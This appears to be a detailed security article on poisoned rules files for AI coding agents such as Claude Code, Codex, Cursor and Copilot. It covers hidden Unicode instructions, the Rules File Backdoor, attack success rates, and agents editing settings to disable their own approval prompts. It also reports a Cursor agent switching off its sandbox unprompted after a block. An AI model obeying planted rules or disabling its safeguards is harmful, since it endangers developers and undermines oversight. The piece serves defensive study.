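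Whoever writes a Cursor rule decides when it loads. It can load in every chat, or only when the conversation includes a certain type of file, the agent judges the rule's description relevant, or the developer mentions the rule by name. An older documentation page, Cursor's *Rules for AI*, compared rules to a system prompt, which would give them higher priority than they have in Claude Code or Codex.

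| | Claude Code (June 2026) | Codex (2026) | Cursor (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main project files | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/rules/` | `AGENTS.md` | `.cursor/rules/`, `AGENTS.md` |
| When they load | Start of the session; some when the agent reads matching files | Start of each run | Start of the chat, or when the rule's condition applies |
| Place in the prompt | User message after the system prompt | User message before the developer's request | Start of the model's context |
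| Project rules against the developer's personal rules | Project rules have priority | Project rules come later and override | Project rules take precedence |

The last row matters most for security. A developer might add a personal rule, for use in every project, that the agent must ask before running an unfamiliar script. All three vendors document an order that favours the repository's rules over personal ones. This order makes sense for indentation, where a project's convention should override personal taste, but it makes no exception for safety rules. In Cursor, only the rules an organisation sets for its whole team rank above the project's.

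The model may not follow this order. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. The warning is meant for developers whose rules the model ignores, but it also means that attackers can't rely on the model to follow theirs.

Text outside a rules file can also become part of the agent's standing instructions. A `CLAUDE.md` can import other files, which can import further files, up to four levels deep. One of Anthropic's examples imports the project's README. Anyone who can change that README can change the agent's instructions, and a reviewer who watches only `CLAUDE.md` would not notice. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project uses external imports.

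Claude Code's `/init` command, which writes a first `CLAUDE.md` for a project, is another path for poisoned instructions. It reads an existing `AGENTS.md` and the rules files of several other tools, including Cursor's old `.cursorrules`, and Anthropic says it incorporates the relevant parts of `AGENTS.md` in the new file. An instruction planted for one product could therefore end up in a file that the developer believes Claude wrote.

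### Why one file affects every later session

A language model retains nothing between sessions. Rules files make up for this, so the tool reloads them every session, but an instruction in a source code comment affects only the sessions in which the agent opens that file.

The rules file can also outlast the developer's own instructions. When a conversation grows too long, coding tools replace it with a summary, a step called compaction, and instructions given only in conversation may be lost. Claude Code then rereads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk and puts it back into the session. If a developer had told the agent early on not to run scripts from `quickbars`, the summary might omit that request while the poisoned file returned in full.

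Deleting the attacker's line does not immediately end its influence. According to an Anthropic help page, Claude Code does not reread the file on every turn, so a change takes effect in the next session, or earlier if the developer compacts the conversation or opens the file through the `/memory` command. Codex rebuilds its instructions on each run, and OpenAI advises a restart when they look out of date. Someone who finds a poisoned rule should therefore close every session that began before the deletion and check the code the agent wrote while the rule was loaded.

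Everyone who downloads the latest version of a shared repository gets the same rules file, so one accepted change to it can affect the agents of a whole team.

### What rules files normally contain

Two studies of Cursor's rules files on GitHub describe the ordinary files that a poisoned one has to resemble to go unnoticed. Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, analysed 401 public repositories, many of them popular, averaging about 7,000 stars. They used a language model to classify the text line by line, and its labels agreed substantially with their own on a sample of 30 repositories. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, collected 12,110 files in the older `.cursorrules` format, most from small projects with a single maintainer.

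Most of the content in rules files resembles ordinary documentation. In Jiang and Nam's sample, 89% of repositories included general guidelines, such as advice on testing, and 85% described the project. Half included directions meant specifically for a language model, such as an instruction to ask questions when a task is unclear.

Rules in some categories closely resemble an attack. In 72% of the repositories, the rules described the project's technology or gave commands to build, set up, run or test it. In 30%, they set out a sequence of steps for the agent to follow, sometimes before it responds to any request. The planted line in `quickbars`, an instruction to run a diagnostic script before any other work, would fit either category. A reviewer cannot reject it merely for giving the agent an order, because rules files are meant to give orders.

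Security advice is less common. Sun and colleagues closely read a sample of 65 files, and about 4.4% of the passages they labelled concerned security or access control.

Developers also copy much of the text in their rules files. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of all lines in their collection exactly duplicated other lines. Excluding complete copies, the average repository still had 16.3% duplicate lines, and the ten repositories with the highest shares each exceeded 96%. Directions for the model were duplicated more often than other content, perhaps because they are easier to reuse across projects. The duplicated lines came from the documentation of other software, similar projects, and public collections such as `awesome-cursorrules`.

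Copying is usually harmless, and neither study looked for malicious rules. But the copying shows that a line can spread to projects whose owners have never heard of its author, and that developers most readily copy the directions most useful to an attacker.

### How a poisoned file arrives

A rules file can reach a developer by several ordinary routes:

- A clone brings it along with the rest of the repository.
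- A fork, which is a separately developed copy of a project, keeps the file even if the original project later deletes it.
- A template or starter kit puts it into every new project that someone creates from it.
- A shared collection offers it to developers who want ready-made rules. Cursor can import rules directly from any GitHub repository the user can access, and it collects every file in its rules format that it finds there.
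- A pull request adds it to a project that people already trust, or changes a file that is already there.

A poisoned rules file can be outside the repository. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` files in the folders above the one where it starts, so one in a Downloads folder would apply to every project that someone unpacks there.

Of these routes, only the pull request normally has the text reviewed before anyone uses it. Shared collections may also review submissions, but until 2025 GitHub did not reliably show their maintainers everything a submission contained.

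### The Rules File Backdoor

The security company Pillar Security demonstrated this problem on March 18, 2025, with a technique that Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, called the Rules File Backdoor. Karliner and his colleagues wrote a Cursor rule that appeared to contain harmless advice on good HTML but also contained instructions in invisible characters.

The researchers then asked Cursor's agent to create a simple HTML page. The agent produced the page but added a script tag, a line that would make a visitor's browser load and run a program from a site standing in for the attacker's. The agent's reply did not mention the extra line.

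The hidden text caused both results by presenting the script as a security requirement and instructing the model not to mention the change. The omission matters because an agent normally ends its work with a short message about what it has done, and a busy developer may read only that. The same model writes the code and the message, so a hidden instruction can affect both.

Karliner showed the same attack in GitHub Copilot. His demonstrations establish that it could work in both products, but not how often it succeeds. Other researchers have since measured the success rate for agents that run commands.

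He also claims that the method bypasses any protection that relies on a human reviewer. This was largely true of the rules file, since its hidden text did not appear in GitHub's pull request reviews. But it was not true of the web page, where the script tag was visible text in a short file that the developer had just requested. Anyone who read the code could have found the tag, though it would have been harder to spot in a larger change.

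Neither Cursor nor GitHub initially accepted the finding as a flaw in its product. Pillar reported it to Cursor on February 26, 2025, and Cursor replied on March 6 that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a fuller explanation and demonstration the next day, but Cursor repeated on March 8 that this was not a vulnerability on its side. GitHub received the report on March 12 and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

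GitHub's answer is reasonable about the script tag, because the user could see it. It does not address the rules file, which GitHub's own website displayed without the hidden text. GitHub corrected this seven weeks later, on May 1, when GitHub (2025) announced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text and referred readers to Pillar's research. GitHub also extended the warning to the page that shows a single commit, or saved set of changes (*Commit details page May updates*, 2025).

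The warning does not block anything. GitHub advises readers to check whether the characters are necessary by opening the file in an editor that displays them, such as VS Code, which highlights them by default. A developer who clones the repository from the command line and goes straight to a coding agent may never see the warning or the highlighting.

### Text that the screen does not show

Computers store text as a series of numbers called code points, which the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Most characters have a visible shape, but some don't. Unicode's tag characters, for example, correspond to the basic English letters and punctuation marks but are normally invisible. The letter "h" is U+0068, and its tag counterpart is U+E0068.

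Take a rules file with the line "Use tabs." and a second version with the word "hi" added in tag characters:

| | Original line | Altered line |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | Use tabs. | Use tabs. |
| Visible code points | U+0055 U+0073 U+0065 U+0020 U+0074 U+0061 U+0062 U+0073 U+002E | The same nine |
| Invisible code points | None | U+E0068 U+E0069 |
| Size in UTF-8, the usual encoding | 9 bytes | 17 bytes |

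Git compares the stored data, so it notices the difference. If someone replaces the original line with the altered one, a diff, the view that reviewers use to compare two versions, marks one line as removed and one as added:

```
- Use tabs.
+ Use tabs.
```

The two lines look identical in a program that does not mark invisible characters. A reviewer might suspect that the diff comes from a stray space at the end of the line, which is common and harmless.

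Poisoning is even harder to spot in a new file, because the diff shows only the added line, with no earlier version beside it, and nothing looks odd. This is probably the more common case, since Sun and colleagues found that 67.3% of the files in their collection never changed after they were created.

The reviewer can't see the hidden "hi", but the editor sends it to the model with the rest of the stored text. Models differ in whether they understand the hidden letters, but the ones behind Cursor and Copilot did in Pillar's demonstrations.

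Besides tag characters, Karliner lists zero-width joiners as a way to hide text. These take up no space and have a legitimate use in combining several emoji into one. Bidirectional marks help display languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, but they can also make text appear in a different order from the order in which it is stored. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* announced a warning for these marks in October 2021, so the 2025 change extended an existing protection to other hidden characters.

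A check for invisible characters would not find a visible character that looks like another. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* describes an example from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl. Replacing one letter of a web address with a nearly identical character from another part of Unicode creates a different address, and reviewers and automated tests can easily miss the change. The remedy was a separate automated check. The same substitution in a rules file could send an agent to the wrong website.

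An attacker can hide instructions in a rules file without using unusual characters. Most rules files are written in Markdown, a simple formatting language whose formatted view leaves out HTML comments, although they remain in the file. Claude Code removes most of these comments from `CLAUDE.md` before it sends the text to the model. Anthropic presents this as a way to leave notes for human maintainers without using tokens, but it also keeps attackers from using the removed comments to pass hidden instructions to the model. Claude Code leaves in comments inside code blocks, and the model can still see the other comments if the agent opens the file with its ordinary reading tool.

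### Why an attacker may not need to hide anything

Invisible text in a rules file works only until someone looks for it, and once found, it is strong evidence of bad intent. A visible sentence about a setup script is easier to notice, but reviewers have more trouble telling whether it is malicious. GitHub's warning about invisible text has probably made visible instructions more attractive to attackers, since they don't trigger the warning.

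A malicious instruction is easier to miss in a long rules file. Jiang and Nam report that the rules they examined averaged 463 lines, with a maximum of 11,076, and that one repository had 56 separate rules files. Cursor's recommended limit of 500 lines is above that average. Anthropic suggests fewer than 200 lines for a `CLAUDE.md`, though its concern is how well the model follows the text, not whether people read it.

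Rules files also tend to be added alongside other changes. Where Sun and colleagues had data on the commit, 60.7% of the additions were in commits that affected more than ten files, and only 14.9% were in commits that added the rules file alone. A reviewer with limited time will probably start with the program code. Reviewers have little reason to look at the rules file again later, because most of these files never change and 95.8% had only one contributor.

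Some authors do not seem to have read their own rules files carefully. Jiang and Nam found rules that still contained a chatbot's conversation, such as "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern for creating a new Cursor rule". Sun and colleagues found a file with conflicting rules for capitalizing component names. If mistakes like these survive in public repositories, a dull sentence about diagnostics could too.

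This evidence is circumstantial because neither study observed anyone reviewing a rules file, and the small projects in Sun and colleagues' collection often had no reviewer other than the author. A direct test would be to give reviewers a pull request with a suspicious rule in plain text and count how many object.

Even a careful tester might miss a poisoned rule in Cursor, because a rule can be set to load only for certain files, such as those that handle payments. If the tester tries out the new rules by asking the agent for a small change elsewhere, the poisoned rule would not load and the agent would behave normally.

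### Insecure code and unwanted commands

The instruction in a poisoned rules file can do harm by leading the agent to write insecure code, as in Pillar's demonstration, or to run a command, as in the `quickbars` example. Different safeguards apply in each case.

A malicious command does its damage as soon as the agent runs it on the developer's machine. Approval prompts and sandboxes may stop it, but reviewing the agent's code afterwards does not help, because theft may leave no change in the project.

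Insecure code does nothing until someone runs it, and that person may be a customer who has never used an AI editor. According to Karliner, an attacker could use a malicious rule to request, for example, weak encryption, a login check that can be bypassed, or debugging code that sends out passwords and keys. The safeguards for commands do little to prevent this, because Cursor and Claude Code's `auto` mode let the agent edit ordinary project files without review, and a sandbox also allows these edits.

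Suppose the planted line in the `quickbars` `AGENTS.md` instead required every exported chart to load a "compatibility script" from an outside address. The developer asks for a two-colour chart and gets one that works. No command has run and no token has left the machine. The harm begins when the developer publishes the chart and visitors' browsers load the script.

Code review is the main protection against this. A reviewer can catch a malicious line because it must appear in the finished code, even if the instruction behind it was invisible. The reviewer still has to recognise the line as wrong. An unfamiliar web address is fairly easy to question, but a reviewer may miss the absence of a check on user input because there is no suspicious line to see.

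GitHub's reply to Pillar, that users are responsible for reviewing suggestions before accepting them, is more reasonable for insecure code than for commands. With auto-run on, a command may finish before the user has anything to review.

### When a README is enough

An attacker can also steer an agent without a rules file. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published on June 25 by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrates this with ordinary setup notes. The researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The agent installed the project's requirements, met an error message with instructions to run a setup command, and ran it. The command fetched further instructions from the internet and ran them, which gave the researchers control of a terminal under the developer's account.

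The setup notes didn't need special priority in the prompt, because the developer had asked for a working project and following the notes was the obvious way to provide one. A person in a hurry would probably have typed the same command. The attack resembles a traditional malicious installer more than a hidden instruction to the model, although the agent made it easier by dealing with the error on its own.

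The repository contained a script that would run whatever an outside server returned. Hall and Engelbrecht emphasise that the repository contained no malicious code, and Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats the point, but this is true only in the narrow sense that the final commands were stored elsewhere. A reviewer who opened the script could have objected to it without knowing what the server would send. The researchers do not specify which permission mode Claude Code was using or how many attempts they made.

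They recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script fetches. This is harder for fetched text because the attacker can change it at any time, so the tool would have to run the exact copy it showed the developer.

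## How often do agents obey a poisoned rules file?

In the main tests of commercial tools, agents obeyed poisoned rules files between 13% and 98% of the time. The best-known figures, 41% to 84%, come from a study of Cursor and Copilot with models from 2025. Later studies found large differences between tools and showed that the attacker's wording can matter as much as the model. Most of these tests ran without approval prompts, so they measure what an agent does when nobody is there to stop it. They do not measure how often developers lose credentials after opening a stranger's repository.

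### What counts as a success

An attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, but researchers disagree about when an instruction counts as carried out. In `quickbars`, for example, the poisoned `AGENTS.md` asks for a diagnostic script that steals cloud tokens. The model may attempt this by proposing the command, and the tool may permit it because the developer approves or has auto-run on. The attack harms the machine only if the script then finds tokens and sends them out.

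Suppose the model proposes the command in 60 of 100 sessions. If developers approve 86% of these requests, the average among Anthropic's paid testers, the script starts in about 52 sessions. If a sandbox blocks the upload in half of those, about 26 sessions end in theft. A report could therefore give the attack's success rate as 60%, 52% or 26%, depending on whether it counts proposed commands, started scripts or completed thefts.

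*SkillBench*, a set of tests released with *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), measures how often agents try to follow malicious skills. Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task seems to call for them. The agent's commands go to a simulated terminal that returns scripted responses, so the high rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reflect attempts that put no real machine at risk.

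*SkillHarm* (2026) checks the state of the test machine after the agent has finished, for example whether particular files exist. It also reports how often the attack worked once the agent had engaged with the malicious file, and how often the agent noticed the problem and refused. Without those figures, a low attack success rate could mean either that the agent resisted or that it never opened the file.

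*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of text planted in repositories, also separates the chance that an agent reads the text from the chance that it obeys after reading. Rules files make the first step more likely because the tool normally loads them automatically, so the agent doesn't have to choose to open them.

### The AIShellJack tests

Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, a program that opens an editor, loads a project with a poisoned rules file, types a request and records the commands the agent runs. They prepared 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The commands in these instructions came from Atomic Red Team, an open-source collection that companies use to test whether their security software detects attacks.

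The researchers removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration" from the descriptions, as a real attacker would. They presented each instruction as a debugging step that the agent had to complete before any other work. Most instructions described a goal, such as listing the machine's environment variables, and left the agent to work out the command.

The researchers planted the instructions in five real rules files from `awesome-cursorrules` and paired each file with a suitable, popular GitHub project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines of code. In the main tests, they asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to its rules. The agent had three minutes, and each of the 2,826 tests ran once.

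A program scored the results by comparing the words in the agent's commands with those in the expected command. It counted an attack as successful if at least 20% of the words matched, or if any word matched that was not part of routine setup, such as changing folders. Because this rule is loose, two researchers checked 339 results by hand. They agreed with the program in 99.1% of cases, but found that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share held for Cursor's highest result in the table below, 83.4%, about 75% of attacks would have been fully carried out.

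All five combinations of editor and model worked on the same TypeScript project:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto (Cursor chooses the model) | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Liu and colleagues give both figures for Gemini in Cursor, with the lower one in their breakdown of outcomes. The editor made a large difference whichever figure is used. Gemini obeyed more often than Claude in Cursor but less often than Claude in Copilot, where Gemini frequently ran ordinary development commands and skipped the planted one.

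Attacks on Cursor's Auto mode succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time, depending on which of the five projects was used. Based on the counts for each type of attack, the rate was highest in the C++ and TypeScript projects, lower in a JavaScript browser extension, and lowest in the two Python projects. The programming language may not be the cause, since each project also had its own code and rules file.

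Success rates also varied by type of attack. In Auto mode, instructions to look around the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for stealing credentials and 62.7% for keeping access to the machine. Sending data out had the lowest rate, 55.6%, although only nine of the instructions tested it. The overall rate is therefore a better measure of whether an attacker can get some command to run than of whether they can complete a theft.

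### What the missing approval prompts do to the figure

Liu and colleagues turned on unrestricted auto-run in both editors, so the editors did not block any command the model proposed. With approval prompts on, the model might propose just as many commands, but a person could refuse some of them. The 84% figure therefore applies only to developers who use unrestricted auto-run. They are a sizeable group, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started that way in 2026.

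The researchers argue that their attacks do not need auto-run. In another 314 tests, they told the agent to put the malicious command into one of the project's source files and run that file. The resulting code contained the malicious pattern in 277 cases, or 88.2%. A developer who later started the program would run the command without having approved it.

This shows that approving terminal commands is not enough by itself. But the 88.2% figure is the share of files that contained the planted code, and the tests did not include a developer who might have read the file first.

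All these rates were measured in 2025, when Cursor was at version 1.2.2 and VS Code at 1.102. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) repeats the range of 41% to 84%, but it reports the same 2025 tests. Since those tests, Cursor has changed its default mode, and both companies offer newer models.

### Tests on models from 2026

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed newer study of rules files, and it covers attacks that use packages, the libraries of ready-made code that programs import. The researchers planted an instruction to replace a well-known package with an attacker-controlled lookalike. The lookalikes worked like the originals but printed a harmless message when they ran. The researchers turned off approval prompts in every tool.

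The researchers measured how often the agent's code imported the lookalike and how often the finished program ran and triggered the message. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the import rate was between 31% and 59%, depending on the package. The second rate was almost the same. Cursor was much more vulnerable, with import rates from 69% to 98%.

A closer look at 87 Claude Code tasks shows how much a single rate can conceal:

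| What Claude Code did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Used the lookalike and cited the rules file as the reason | 22 |
| Used the lookalike without comment | 2 |
| Recognised the attack but used the lookalike anyway | 3 |
| Tried the lookalike, then returned to the real package when the import failed | 33 |
| Refused because the instruction looked suspicious | 16 |
| Used the real package and did not mention the instruction | 11 |

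The attack succeeded in 27 of the 87 tasks, or 31%. Claude Code also complied at first in another 33 tasks where the import failed, so it attempted the attacker's action in 60 tasks, or 69%. Those 33 attacks failed because the lookalike package was not yet installed and the agent went back to the real one instead of installing it. Neither the model's caution nor an approval prompt stopped them. An attacker who could get the lookalike onto the machine beforehand might succeed considerably more often.

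These tasks were easier for the attacker than most real work because they asked for a new file. On 43 tasks that required changes across an existing project, the average import rate was 18.6%, compared with 79.3% in the main tests on five open models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code made the planted text a smaller part of what the model read. Their rules file was also shorter than ordinary ones, which run to hundreds of lines. In one prompt they break down, the attacker's text took up 139 of the file's 475 tokens.

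*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested rules files and skills that already contained a malicious instruction, using each tool's official default settings. It judged success by the state of files or simulated applications afterwards. Codex with GPT-5.4 carried out the harmful action in 63.3% of cases with a poisoned `AGENTS.md`, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in 13.3% of cases with a poisoned `CLAUDE.md`.

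The following table sets these results beside the extremes from 2025. For Wang and colleagues, it gives the stricter rate, for code that ran.

| Study and date | Tool and model | Poisoned file | Approval mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Cursor, Auto | Rules file | No prompts | 83.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rules file | No prompts | 41.1% |
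| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Rules file | No prompts | 31–58% |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | Cursor, Auto | Rules file | No prompts | 66–98% |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | Cursor, Composer 2.5 | Rules file | No prompts | 79–93% |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | OpenHands (an open-source agent), GPT-5.5 | Rules file | No prompts | 39–98% |
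| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Rules file | Tool's defaults | 13.3% |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Rules file | Tool's defaults | 63.3% |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Skill | Tool's defaults | 30.0% |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Skill | Tool's defaults | 66.7% |

Rows can be compared fairly only if they come from the same study and use the same kind of poisoned file. Even then, the comparison is between whole products, including their models. For example, Wang and colleagues tested Cursor and Claude Code with the same planted text, but the two products used different models.

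Claude Code's 13.3% and 31–58% come from tests with different models, attacks and definitions of success, so they do not show that default settings cut the risk by half or more. Li and colleagues' rates also do not separate actions the model declined from actions the tool blocked. Claude Code completed the user's own task in only 36.7% of the `CLAUDE.md` cases, compared with 76.7% for Codex and `AGENTS.md`, so it may sometimes have avoided harm because it got little done.

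Li and colleagues calculated each rate from 30 cases. Even if the cases were a random sample, four successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The sample was not random, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on another agent with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model. These attacks are therefore harder for agents to resist than randomly chosen ones would be.

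Claude Code was the most resistant of the commercial coding tools in both sets of 2026 tests, and *Beyond the Payload* also found it more resistant than Codex. However, a 31% success rate against it would still be very useful to an attacker.

### Wording, and the limits of better models

Small changes in wording can make an attack work or fail. Liu and colleagues tried 20 of their instructions in Cursor with different framing. Between 15 and 19 succeeded when the text presented the action as compulsory, and at most one succeeded when it didn't. The developer's request made little difference. Even when asked to rewrite the README, the agent followed 18 of the 20 instructions.

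*SkillJect* (2026) reports a similar contrast for skills in Claude Code. Openly malicious instructions never worked with any of the four models tested, but automatically refined instructions succeeded 80.7% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues also used automatic refinement, on a different agent from the ones they later attacked. An attacker could therefore prepare the text without access to the victim's tool.

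Some of Wang and colleagues' examples of the refined text were in capital letters and announced a mandatory migration from one package to another. A person reading the rules file would probably notice such text, so these rates apply mainly to files that nobody reads.

Real attackers seem to write less effective text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 hidden instructions found on GitHub against five models, including Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5. The attacks failed against four models but worked about one time in five on a small, fast one. Most of the instructions targeted agents that sort incoming issue reports, and the tools were mock-ups. Opus returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which does not show that it recognised an attack.

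When Wang and colleagues kept the agent program the same and changed only the model, however, the more capable model obeyed the poisoned file more often. The small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the lookalike in 23% to 50% of tasks, while the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 95% to 100%. They think stronger models follow rules files more faithfully, including the part the attacker wrote.

The two findings are compatible. A capable model may be better at spotting a strange command in an issue report, where commands do not belong, and better at obeying what looks like a project rule. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Skill-Inject* that many defences look for instructions where there should be only data, but a skill consists of instructions, so the model has to judge whether a particular instruction is harmful.

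The near-zero rates that Anthropic reported for attacks through browser tools may not hold for rules files. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, models that resisted all 140 hand-written attacks in a browser could still fail when the attack came in a coding skill.

### One poisoned file, many sessions

A rules file loads in every session, so even an instruction that seldom works gets many chances, and theft may require only one success. If the attack has a chance *p* of working in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per session, the chance of at least one success in 20 sessions is about 64%.

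This calculation assumes that sessions are independent, which they may not be. The same model reads the same file each time, often for similar tasks, and may well react the same way. If the planted instruction works half the time in one project out of ten and never in the other nine, the average is still 5% per session, but after 20 sessions the attack will have succeeded in only about 10% of the projects. In general, when some projects are consistently more vulnerable than others, applying the formula to the average rate gives too high a figure.

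Published success rates do not show which case is closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues tried each of the 314 instructions once in each setting, so the 83.4% success rate could mean that every instruction works most of the time, or that 262 always work and the other 52 never do.

A failed attack can also reduce later risk. In some of Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code refused the instruction and warned the user about `CLAUDE.md`. If a developer responds to such a warning by removing the text, later sessions won't load it.

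The risk also increases over time because the attacker can revise the text if the developer keeps downloading updates, and the attack may work on a new kind of task after failing on earlier ones. Schmotz and colleagues tried each openly harmful instruction five times, varying the skill, the position of the planted line and the user's task. For most models, more than half of the instructions worked at least once. If the tries were independent, a 13% success rate per try would be enough for half of the instructions to work at least once.

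An agent can also write an attacker's instruction into its own rules file, where it can affect later sessions. In a separate set of tests, Li and colleagues started with a clean rules file and put malicious text in outside material that the agent had to read. Claude Code copied the attacker's instruction into `CLAUDE.md` in 43.3% of cases, and Codex copied it into `AGENTS.md` in 76.7%.

Independence matters less for an attacker who publishes a poisoned file widely. At an average success rate of 5%, the attacker can expect 50 successes in a thousand sessions, whether those successes are spread evenly among developers or concentrated in a few vulnerable projects.

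## Can a poisoned file make an agent weaken its own safeguards?

A poisoned file can make an agent weaken its own safeguards if the agent can write to the files that control it. Researchers have led agents to switch off their own approval prompts and to add commands that the editor later ran automatically. The agent has to obey only one instruction, to edit a settings file, and that edit can look like ordinary project setup. Microsoft, Amazon and Cursor have each fixed a flaw of this kind. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a file on a customer's computer with instructions for OpenAI's Codex to change its own settings and install malware.

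### How one edit removes the next check

Editors often let an agent change project files without asking, since the developer can review and undo the changes later. That works for most source code, but not for a file that controls what the agent may do, because the editor may act on the change before the developer reviews it.

Suppose the `AGENTS.md` in `quickbars` asks for such an edit before it mentions the diagnostic script:

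1. The developer trusts the folder and asks for a chart. The editor passes `AGENTS.md` to the model, including a line that presents the settings change as part of preparing the project.
2. The agent makes the edit with its file-writing tool. If the tool treats the settings file like any other project file, the developer sees no prompt.
3. The editor reads the changed file, either at once, at the end of the agent's turn or when the developer next opens the folder.
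4. The new setting removes a check or supplies a command. If it turns off approval prompts, the agent can run the diagnostic script without asking. If it defines a task or a hook, the editor runs the command itself.

With approval prompts off, the model still has to propose the harmful command, and it may refuse. Once a task or hook is in place, it can run without the model, and the sandbox around the agent's commands may not confine it.

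Workspace Trust doesn't stop this chain, because the developer has already trusted the folder and that trust covers files the agent adds. If the developer later finds the planted line and deletes it from `AGENTS.md`, the altered setting remains.

An agent may weaken a safeguard even when no attacker asks it to. In one test that Help Net Security describes, Cursor's agent switched off the sandbox after the sandbox blocked a command, although the malicious web page contained no instruction to switch it off.

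### Copilot and its approval setting

*GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the best-documented case, CVE-2025-53773, in VS Code. Copilot's agent could create and change project files without approval, and it saved them to disk immediately. One of those files, `.vscode/settings.json`, could contain an experimental setting, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, that turned off every confirmation. The setting worked in the ordinary release of VS Code, even if the developer had not enabled any experimental features.

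The researcher put instructions in a source code file and used Copilot's chat with that file. Copilot added the setting, which immediately stopped its prompts, and then ran a terminal command that opened the calculator. The same instructions could have come from a web page or an issue report. A version written in invisible characters also worked several times, but Embrace The Red found it unreliable. Models often refused to follow it, and VS Code marked the characters on screen.

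The post also warns that code running on one developer's machine could spread to colleagues by planting the same instructions in that developer's other projects. This was a prediction, and CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on August 13, 2025, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025).

Microsoft received the report on June 29, 2025, replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. At least two other researchers had found the flaw independently. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) rates it 7.8 out of 10 and gives a fixed version for Visual Studio 2022, Microsoft's larger development program, but no version numbers for Copilot.

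The first fix may have been incomplete. In November 2025, a researcher posting as Ari_MaccariTA claimed to have bypassed it and said Microsoft had responded with a second fix, CVE-2025-64660. The researcher did not explain the method in the post, which Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces. The claim is plausible because Embrace The Red had already told Microsoft that Copilot could also write to `.vscode/tasks.json` or add a malicious MCP server, neither of which requires the approval setting.

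GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin later tested prompt injection against Copilot's agent. According to The Stack, he found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model but could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users need to keep confirming actions for now, which is a problem if the agent can turn off confirmations.

### Kiro, Cursor and commands that run later

AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-10591* (June 2, 2026) explains that crafted instructions could make the file-writing tool in Amazon's editor Kiro change "execution-sensitive paths" such as `.vscode/tasks.json`. A command added there then ran automatically when the developer opened the folder.

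Inspecting a repository before opening it works against ordinary malicious repositories but not against this attack. A developer who inspected `quickbars` would find no automatic task, because the agent would not have written it yet. The task might start days later, when the developer had no reason to connect it with a request for a chart. AWS offers no workaround and recommends updating to version 0.11 or later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) lists the severity as 8.8 or 8.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system.

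Cursor's CVE-2026-48124 flaw let hooks in `.claude/settings.local.json` run without separate approval. According to Debian's entry, an agent could create this file itself, and the hook ran as soon as the agent's turn ended and could run again after later turns. The attacker therefore did not have to wait for the developer to reopen the folder.

The entry lists sandbox escape as one possible result. As in Docker's warning about shared project folders, the agent can create the hook within the sandbox's limits, and Cursor then runs the command outside them.

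### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security sells software that monitors coding agents. On one customer's computer, the software stopped an agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever published their account on October 22, 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

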